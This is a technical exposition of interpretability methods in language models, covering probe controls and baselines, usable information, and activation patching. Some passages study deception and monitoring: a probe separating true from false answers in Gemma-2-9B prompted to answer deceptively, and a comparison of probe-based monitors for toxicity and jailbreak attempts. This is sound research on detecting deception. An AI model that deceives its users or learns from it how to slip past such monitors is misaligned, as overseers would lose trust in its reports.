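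Shuffling the labels separately for every example is a different test from a control task. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 10.6% after training on shuffled labels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A probe trained this way learns nothing that applies to the test set, so shuffling can expose a leak between training and test data but not memorisation of words. A control task can expose memorisation because each word keeps its tag, so whatever the probe memorises also works on the test set.

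*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a single tag, even though a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. This makes pure memorisation the best strategy on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, and the state usually identifies the word, so a high control score may reflect how clearly the model encodes word identity as well as how much the probe can memorise. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe has learned the task by itself.

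*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising many arbitrary labels increases the total, so the measure reflects a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

*Probing Classifiers* notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapted them to token positions. When copied into a run without a chain of thought, states from early in the text recover the right answer more often than later ones. A probe trained to predict whether a state will recover the answer could therefore score well just by detecting the state's position in the text.

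The paper tested this with two sets of control labels. The first set gave all states at a position the same random label, and probes trained on these labels had an average AUROC of 0.615 in Llama 3.1 8B. The second set shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed their link to individual questions, and probes trained on these labels scored 0.552. Probes trained on the real labels in their original order averaged 0.836, far more than position alone could explain.

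This control matters for probes that cover many positions at once. If each cell of the grid has its own probe, all of that probe's states come from one position, so it can't use position to tell them apart. The control for such a probe is closer to Hewitt and Liang's original, with a random label for each word or name that can fill the position.

### Baselines from the text and the token embedding

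A probe can also score well because the variable is easy to guess from the words in the prompt. Researchers check for this by training a classifier that has no access to the model's processing. One common choice is a classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to words that are rare in the other texts. Another is a probe on the token embedding, the vector for a token before the first layer changes it.

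In *From Encoding to Generation*, the best probe identified the emotion in a description with 63.6% accuracy, at layer 11. The TF-IDF classifier scored 54.6% and the embedding probe 54.5%, so the layers after the embedding added about nine points. Comparing the best probe only with guessing, at 10%, would make the evidence that the model has worked out the emotion look stronger than it is.

A single baseline can miss a cue, so *Represented but misread* (2026) used four: short sequences of characters; words and word pairs; 14 surface statistics, such as text length and punctuation; and the average token embedding. Probing a model with random weights is another option, but it overlaps with the embedding baseline. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on such models beat the most-frequent-label baseline, mostly by using word identity, but did far worse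 than probes on trained models.

Baselines have changed how researchers interpret some well-known results. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used linear probes on the names of places and events to predict their coordinates and dates, and presented the results as evidence that language models build representations of space and time. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same method to static word vectors, which stay the same for each word in every sentence. Probes on averages of these vectors explained about half the variance in places' coordinates and people's years of death. Probes on static vectors made for specific entities explained 79% and 80%, matching the language models Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death. Language models still had an advantage over the baseline, and the paper does not conclude that they lack a model of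 the world. It recommends reporting how large the advantage is and whether it reflects a finer version of what word associations already provide or a different kind of structure.

To support a claim about timing, a probe must be compared with a baseline that is given exactly the text the model has processed up to the probed position. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* made this comparison using stories written by four models. At the end of each event, probes predicted whether later events would involve changes within a character, between characters or in the story's world. For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each type. The researchers then gave a separate embedding model the same text, cut off at the same character, and trained classifiers on its output. The probes beat both main versions of this text baseline only for the next event,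 by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, which has a maximum of 1. Events further ahead may be predictable because the story so far makes them likely.

When a probe is applied after a model has written out its reasoning, the baseline's input should include that reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, found that probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the reasoning and substantially after it. The classifier's input was only the prompt, so some of the probes' later advantage may come from words in the written reasoning.

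### Predicting the state from the features

Researchers can also separate correlated features by reversing the probe. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoding probe. The probe is a regression that predicts the model's state from known features, such as word identity and grammatical category. The researchers remove one feature at a time, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance grows. If removing grammatical category makes the prediction worse while word identity is still included, the state contains information about grammar that word identity does not account for.

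An encoding probe can also compare how much different features contribute to a model's state. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures do not show which has more influence on the state, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The encoding probe measures both on the same scale, by the growth in unexplained variance. Shen and colleagues report that syntactic and lexical features contributed independently to the states of the text and speech models they tested. They also note that the method is observational, so it cannot show what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

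### Usable information and conditional probing

Comparing probes with baselines requires a definition of information that accounts for how hard the information is to extract. Shannon's mutual information does not, because it assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing about them.

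Their alternative defines information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes. For a variable $Y$ and a state $X$,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the correct value $y$ given the state $x$. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$ is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can reach when given the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss without it. The difference, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is the usable information, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

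The prompt "A=1+B, B=2; A=?" shows why the family of probes matters. Suppose again that both digits vary at random and the probe has to predict whether A is odd. Suppose also that the state has one entry for whether the first digit is odd and another for whether B is odd. A is odd when exactly one of the digits is odd, so the two entries determine the answer and the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of them separates the odd cases from the even ones, so the best linear probe can only guess, and the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If a later layer writes the answer into a separate entry, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. An onset position found with linear probes is therefore where the variable becomes linearly readable, which may come after the state first determines it.

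*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to measure what a state adds to a baseline. Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the state's score, but this goes wrong if the two contain different parts of the answer. Suppose the baseline is the word embedding, which gives the part of speech of every unambiguous word, and the state at a late layer gives it only for ambiguous words. The state would score lower than the embedding and seem to add nothing, although it contains what the embedding lacks.

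Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. Let $B$ now stand for the baseline's vector and $\phi(X)$ for the state. One probe receives the two joined together, and the other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

If performance is the negative average log loss, this difference estimates how much usable information the state adds to the baseline. For parts of speech in ELMo, simple subtraction gave a gain over the word embedding of 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the apparent decline between the layers. In the twelve-layer transformer RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech declined in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embedding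 had declined.

### Copies carried forward by attention

Hewitt and colleagues used the word embedding as their baseline, but the formula works equally well with the state at an earlier position, which lets us check for copying. In the arithmetic prompt, B is readable at the token "2" and may also be readable at the semicolon that follows. If the first probe already receives the state at "2", adding the state at the semicolon cannot improve its prediction of B. It could improve the prediction of A if the model computes the sum only at the semicolon.

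A gain of zero shows that the later position adds no information that the tested probes can use. Only an intervention can determine whether the layers that produce the answer read B from "2" or from the semicolon.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy at an earlier position can change how the score is interpreted. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probed for judgments about people's behaviour, such as whether someone acted intentionally, just before the model gave its verdict. Accuracy averaged 71.1% there, compared with 73.8% at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The score at the verdict is therefore not evidence that the reasoning produced these judgments. However, Qwen3-8B's states became more informative about several of the judgments by the time of the verdict.

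Attention copies only some of the information at the positions it reads from. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* blocked the position that produces the next token from attending to a name, so it could get the name only from the surrounding words. The model generally could not recover the name from those words, even though they had attended to it. The exceptions were descriptions true of the named entity and closely associated with it. This experiment tests what the model can retrieve, so a probe might still find traces of the name in the surrounding words.

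### Labels that coincide with the source of the data

The way a researcher assembles a dataset can make a probe's task trivial. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave 750 problems to Qwen3-14B, 250 for each of three types of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different collection, with its own subjects, wording and layout. A probe trained to identify the collection necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels were identical.

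Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the states everything that the collection, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because each type of reasoning came from its own collection. Removing what the collection predicts therefore also removes the average differences between the types, whatever caused them. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate representations for the three types.

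Each label in the dataset has to occur in more than one source. For example, a researcher can write deductive and inductive problems in the same format. The researcher can then train the probe on some sources and test it on others. If each label comes from its own source, regression after the fact cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the source.

### Properties that the task does not require

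A probe can pass all of these checks and still find information that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models trained on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between the three answers. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

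For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equally large random sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed both versions for the property, using sentences in which it did vary. The probe's test sentences did not contain the words that signalled the property in its training sentences, so memorising words could not explain a high score. The table gives results for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

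| Word vectors at the start of training | Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Ordinary pairs | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pre-trained | Property held constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Ordinary pairs | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Property held constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant during training made almost no difference to the probes' scores. Starting from random word vectors lowered the scores considerably, which suggests that much of what the probes detected came from the pre-trained vectors rather than from the task. Even with random vectors, the probes scored well above chance, and it again did not matter whether the property varied during training.

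Ravichander and colleagues found the same result in a more tightly controlled, artificial task. The model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes could still detect from the model's states whether a string contained a c. The probes were less accurate on smaller models, although those models did the main task equally well. This suggests that spare capacity lets a model keep information it does not need.

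These models were small and predate the widespread use of transformers. The problem is probably at least as serious for a large language model, because it learns to predict all kinds of text. Keeping track of tense can help with some of those predictions even if the behaviour under study does not depend on tense.

### Splitting a true/false probe into features

Even when a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour, the parts that the probe weights most heavily may not be the ones the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts instructed the model to answer deceptively. The probe read layer 20 at the last token before the answer and reached an AUROC of 0.98.

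The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This one had 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction. The team ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

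They then removed sets of features from the state and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. With sets of the same size, removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The gap was smaller in a stricter test, in which the team chose the features using one half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The probe-only features therefore had some influence on the model.

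The team selected the shared features partly for their influence on the output, but a comparison of five sets of 16 features shows that this selection does not fully explain their advantage. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
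| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive for the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Choosing features by sensitivity alone worked no better than choosing them by alignment alone. The most effective set was chosen by both how strongly each feature was active and how closely it aligned with the probe. Removing a feature that aligns closely with the probe's direction changes little if the feature is rarely active.

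Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe had found something the model uses. However, the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features produced the effect. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. It flipped the answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False". These results come from one model and one layer, and other probes may behave differently.

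How much a readable direction affects behaviour also varies between models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode the category an item belongs to, such as an animal's group. For organisms, these directions identified the category with 90% accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. Using them to switch the model's prediction to another category worked 65% of the time in Llama but only 12% in Qwen.

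### What a low score leaves open

A probe can score low because it had too few training examples, even if the model represents the property. Early studies quoted in *Probing Classifiers* took a low score as a sign that the model does not represent it. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320. When accuracy nearly levels off like this, it suggests that more data would help little. If accuracy is still climbing at the largest sample, the score is only a lower limit on what the probe could reach with more data.

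The state may also encode the variable in a form that the probe cannot read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with a variable but little usable information, as with the two parity entries above. A more flexible probe can reveal such a code, but it also makes a control task more important.

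Information can also be arranged differently for each question. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the weakest probe was for Qwen 2.5 7B on a task about judging causes, with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The probe had to use one direction for all questions. When the researchers instead built a separate direction for each question from the same states and turned the model's state towards it, accuracy on the task reached 86%, compared with 55% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Building the separate directions required the right answers, so the result shows that the states contained something useful, but not that anyone could have extracted it without those answers.

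Finally, the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable. After reading "A=1+B, B=2", a model could store the equation and the value of B and leave the addition until it needs A. A probe for A would fail before the addition, although the state contains everything needed to compute A. The weak probes for A in the study by Kudo and colleagues are compatible with this. Probing for the inputs to a computation as well as its result helps detect such cases. Researchers can also use the same number of examples to probe for something that must be present, such as the current token. If that probe also fails, the set-up is probably at fault.

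### Prediction, monitoring and claims about content

Probes are still suitable for questions that do not concern whether the model itself uses a variable. Shen and colleagues think ordinary probes may be indispensable for finding out whether a model stores sensitive information, such as a speaker's identity. If an outsider can extract the identity from the model's states, there is a privacy risk even if the model never uses it. Ravichander and colleagues likewise accept probing as a way to learn what representations contain when someone plans to reuse them for another task.

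Suitable controls can provide good support for a claim about content. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probes trained on the real labels beat probes trained on labels shuffled within each position. This held for all 50 combinations of task and model, including the weak case above. To check that their method had found individual categories rather than a general difference between items and categories, Sakata and colleagues shuffled the categories in the test data. Accuracy fell from 74–84% to below 2%.

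A monitor only has to predict well, so it should mainly be compared with methods that make the same prediction with less compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared a TF-IDF classifier with probes transferred from one model to another without new labels. The table gives AUROC.

| Target | Text classifier | Probe on Qwen-3B | Probe on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
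| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

The probes clearly did better than the text classifier on sentiment, where word counts miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". The text classifier did better than either probe at detecting jailbreaking, which means attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These results partly reflect the labels available, since the text classifier was trained on labelled examples and the transferred probes needed none for the new model. A developer with enough labelled jailbreak attempts might still do better with the text classifier, at least on attempts that resemble the training data.

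## Patching activations to find the positions a model relies on

Activation patching is the usual way to find the positions a model relies on. It copies a state from one run of the model into another. Repeating this at every position and layer gives a map of effects to compare with the probe grid.

### One patch, step by step

The arithmetic prompt serves as an example again, this time for an imaginary model that answers straight after the question mark.

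1. Write two prompts that differ in one fact and have the same number of tokens. The recipient prompt is "A=1+B, B=2; A=?", with the answer 3. The donor prompt is "A=1+B, B=5; A=?", with the answer 6.
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the residual stream at every position and layer.
3. Run the model on the recipient prompt and record its output.
4. Run the recipient prompt again, but overwrite the residual stream at one position and layer with the saved donor state. Everything downstream then computes from the changed state.
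5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the donor's.
6. Repeat for every position and layer, and for many pairs of prompts.

The usual measure in step 5 is a difference between logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Let $D$ be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's answer, here "6" minus "3". The normalised effect of a patch is

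$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is −2.0 in the recipient run, where the model makes "3" about seven times as probable as "6", and +3.0 in the donor run, where it makes "6" about twenty times as probable as "3". If the patch brings $D$ to +1.5, the effect is $(1.5 + 2.0)/(3.0 + 2.0) = 0.70$. An effect of 0 means that the patch left $D$ unchanged, and 1 means that it brought $D$ to its donor value. Values below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

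The map below is invented. Layer 0 stands for the token vectors before the first layer.

| Patched after layer | 8: "=" | 9: "2" | 10: ";" | 11: "A" | 12: "=" | 13: "?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

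The model's architecture fixes some of these values in advance, which makes them useful for checking the code. Position 8 comes before the prompts diverge, so its states are identical in both runs and patching it does nothing. At layer 0, patching position 9 has the same effect as replacing the 2 with a 5 in the prompt. At the top layer, patching affects the answer only at the last position.

After layer 8, changing the state at the digit still changes the answer almost completely. After layer 24, it has almost no effect, and changing the state at the question mark changes the answer instead. This is a handoff, in which the model stops using the copy of some information at one token position and starts using a copy at a later one. Changing the state at the semicolon has almost no effect at any layer, even if a probe can recover B there.

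The state at the question mark could contain B, the finished sum or something else that differs between the runs, and the map does not show which. A donor that differs in both numbers, such as "A=3+B, B=5; A=?", can narrow this down. If the patched state supplies only B, the model should answer 6, which is the recipient's 1 plus the donor's 5. If it supplies only the number added to B, the answer should be 5, which is the donor's 3 plus the recipient's 2. If it supplies the sum, or both numbers, the answer should be 8.

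### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known early use of this method on language models is a study of factual recall, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who called their version causal tracing. They had GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, complete 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

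The donor run used the normal prompt. For the recipient run, the team added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model lost information about the subject. They then restored one state at a time from the donor run and recorded the probability of the correct answer. The noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

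The map showed two regions where patching had a strong effect. The late site was in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, which was expected because the model produces its answer there. The early site was a new finding, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, several words before the model had to answer.

Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which mattered at the early site. Restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored a state at the last subject token while keeping the later MLPs at that token fixed at their noisy outputs. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, so their influence had passed through those MLPs. The team proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies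 the result to the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also tested this account by rewriting the weights of one middle MLP layer to insert a new fact. The edit worked on 99.8% of test statements, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer worked on 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model originally stored the fact.

Later studies found the two sites in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. In the medical model Meditron3, *What's in a Name?* measured peak effects of 0.18 at the last token of a drug's name (layer 4) and 0.27 at the last token of the prompt (layer 25), but only 0.01 at the token right after the name. The role of the MLPs seems to hold in fewer models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember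 Facts the Same Way?* (2025), the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the last subject token in models based on Qwen.

### Swapped tokens or added noise

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such maps depend on the details of the method, starting with how the recipient prompt is made. Instead of adding noise to the subject, a researcher can replace it with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower".

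The team compared noise with swapped subjects on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching the MLP outputs at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

Adding noise may produce states that never occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in a name-completion task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had analysed in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads at the last token, called name movers, copy the name they attend to. In normal runs, they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with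 "Mary" makes "John" the answer, and the heads showed the same pattern with the names reversed, as they should. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

The damage from noise also limited what a patch could restore. Patching the heads that direct the name movers fully restored the model's preference after a swap (normalised effect 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens when a suitable swap exists, though they do not dismiss results from noise as illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise.

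A swap also lets the researcher choose which property to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Using a donor sentence about the Louvre traces the landmark, while using an Italian version traces the language. In the names task, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead. One pair of prompts can therefore miss positions or heads that another pair reveals.

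Swapping activations between two prompts is harder when the prompts differ in length. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches section markers such as "TASK" and "ACTION" in the two prompts and interpolates the positions between them. This puts each activation in the right section, though it may be at a different word.

### Restoring or disrupting

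Meng's experiment involved patching a state from an intact run into a damaged one, so an effect meant that the state was sufficient to restore the behaviour. A researcher can also patch a damaged state into an intact run. If the behaviour breaks, the intact state was necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric.

Suppose a model's answer depends on states at two positions. If the model needs both states, disrupting one in an intact run ruins the answer, but restoring one in a damaged run has no effect, so a study that only restores states can miss positions that work together. If either state is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but disrupting one has no effect, so a study that only disrupts states can miss redundant copies.

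Restoring activations can also miss earlier components, because the donor state at a late layer already contains the results of everything that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words. Restoring components one at a time finds only the neuron, while disrupting them also finds the head and both words.

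*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about how researchers word their conclusions. If patching a site changes the output, that site is sufficient to shift the output, but it may not be necessary, let alone the only mechanism. The paper endorses testing both directions as a practical step towards closing this gap.

### Single layers, windows and sets of positions

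Patching the residual stream at a single layer often has a large effect, because it replaces everything that the layers so far have written at that position. A single MLP or attention layer contributes much less, so researchers who patch the outputs of these layers often replace several neighbouring ones at once.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching such a window has a larger effect than patching its layers separately. They patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers and compared the totals with the effects of joint patches. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, the joint patches peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the totals for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch may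 stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole, and Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first.

Whether to patch one position or several matters just as much. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, studied prompts that redefine a word, for instance by stating that "small" means "big" and then asking for a synonym of "small". The old meaning makes the model more likely to answer "tiny". The donor prompts replaced "small" with a vague word such as "thing", which removed the conflict between the old and new meanings. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang patched three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning and the word in the question.

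Patching all three positions recovered 0.92 to 1.06 of the preference that the conflict had removed. At the same layers, patching the best pair recovered 0.59 to 0.89. The best pair was always the two positions where the prompts' words differed. The third position held the same token in both prompts, so its contribution came from what the model had added to that token's activations from context.

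Patching early layers at positions where the words differ is close to editing the prompt, so the results need careful interpretation. Wang found that patching the pair could give strong recovery near the input when the best layer for the pair was used. The third position's advantage therefore holds only at particular layers. Patching every position at one layer must reproduce the donor's output exactly, so it only tests whether the code is correct.

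### Logits, probabilities and generated text

The special importance of the last subject token depends partly on the measure. Meng and colleagues measured probabilities. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at all positions and compared the summed effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large in probability, but only 1.22 times as large in logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference.

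Probabilities respond unevenly to changes in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero. In the names task, swapping a name left the original answer with a probability of only 0.03 in the recipient run, so a head that works against that answer could lower its probability by at most 0.03. Measuring probability missed one such head for this reason, but measuring the logit difference revealed it.

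Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of the recipient's answer and so raise $D$, which looks like a move towards the donor. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. In Wang's study, patches from the wrong items lowered the logit of the familiar answer by 5.3 to 13.7, which in every model was at least as much as the successful patches lowered it. These patches failed because they lowered the logit of the correct answer even more.

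Some behaviours take more than one token to appear. To test whether a patch changes a rhyme six words later, the researcher has the model write the line and counts how often the rhyme changes. These counts measure the behaviour directly, but they miss effects too small to change a word. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a model and consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a finding. Using both also shows whether a large effect on the logits changes what the model writes.

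### Controls

Patching inserts a state from another run, which may disturb the output regardless of what that state contains. The main control is to use a donor unrelated to the fact under study. Wang took all three states from a different item, repeated this with 50 random reassignments per model and found average effects between −0.58 and −4.16. Replacing only the state at the new meaning with one from another item reduced recovery in all 142 cases. The other items usually had a different word in that position, so this result does not show whether the model needed the word itself or its link to the definition.

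The test is more specific when the control closely matches the donor. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses control donors that follow the same rule as the matched donor but contain different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from content that does not depend on the tokens. The study also patches equal numbers of randomly chosen attention heads, and counts a result only if the matched patch has a larger effect than both controls.

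*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) controls for a general bias towards one answer by patching activations from donor prompts that state a constraint explicitly into two groups of recipient prompts. The constraint applies but is unstated in the first group, and the researchers removed it from the second. They decided in advance that the patch had to shift the log-probability gap between the answers by more than 1.0 in the first group and by no more than 1.0, in either direction, in the second.

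Overwriting a state with zeros is a cruder test because it removes everything at the site, including grammar and position. A large effect therefore does not show that the model used the variable of interest there. Models also don't normally produce states of all zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and instead used average activations over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about who gave what to whom.

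Patching a state into its own run should change nothing, so any change points to a bug. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) includes this check and also reports a statistical problem. The study first subtracted the recipient's value from both the donor's value and the patched value, then compared the two differences. This method failed a test with shuffled donors because both differences contained the same recipient term and so tended to rise and fall together. The study therefore used regression to predict the patched output, with the donor's and recipient's outputs as separate terms.

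Finally, a map needs many prompt pairs and an estimate of how much it varies between samples. If a study uses each pair in both directions, the two results are not independent, so resampling should keep them together. If a pair has almost the same $D$ in both runs, such as −2.0 and −1.9, a random change of 0.1 would count as a full effect. *What's in a Name?* excluded pairs whose outputs differed too little. Another remedy is to average the numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

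As with probes, the best cell must be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. Wang split the items 200 times per model, using one part to choose the layer and the other to test it. The three positions kept their advantage over the best pair in 83–100% of splits.

### Blocking attention between positions

A patching map suggests roughly when information moves, because the effect of patching fades at one position and grows at another. Attention knockout tests the route by stopping one position from attending to another at chosen layers, without patching the states.

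An attention head at position $r$ gives position $c$ a weight proportional to $\exp(s_{rc} + M_{rc})$, where $s_{rc}$ is a score that the head computes. The mask $M_{rc}$ is normally 0 for positions up to $r$ and $-\infty$ for later ones, which keeps the model from looking ahead. To block a route from $c$ to $r$, the researcher sets

$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

for every head in the chosen layers. The weight becomes zero, and the remaining positions share what it would have received.

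In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied this to about 1,200 factual prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the remaining words give the relation, and the answer is "Apple". They blocked the last token from attending to either the subject or the relation words, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

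Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and the critical layers for these words came earlier. The order of the layers was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence. The last token therefore seems to first collect information about the relation, and later retrieve the matching fact from the subject.

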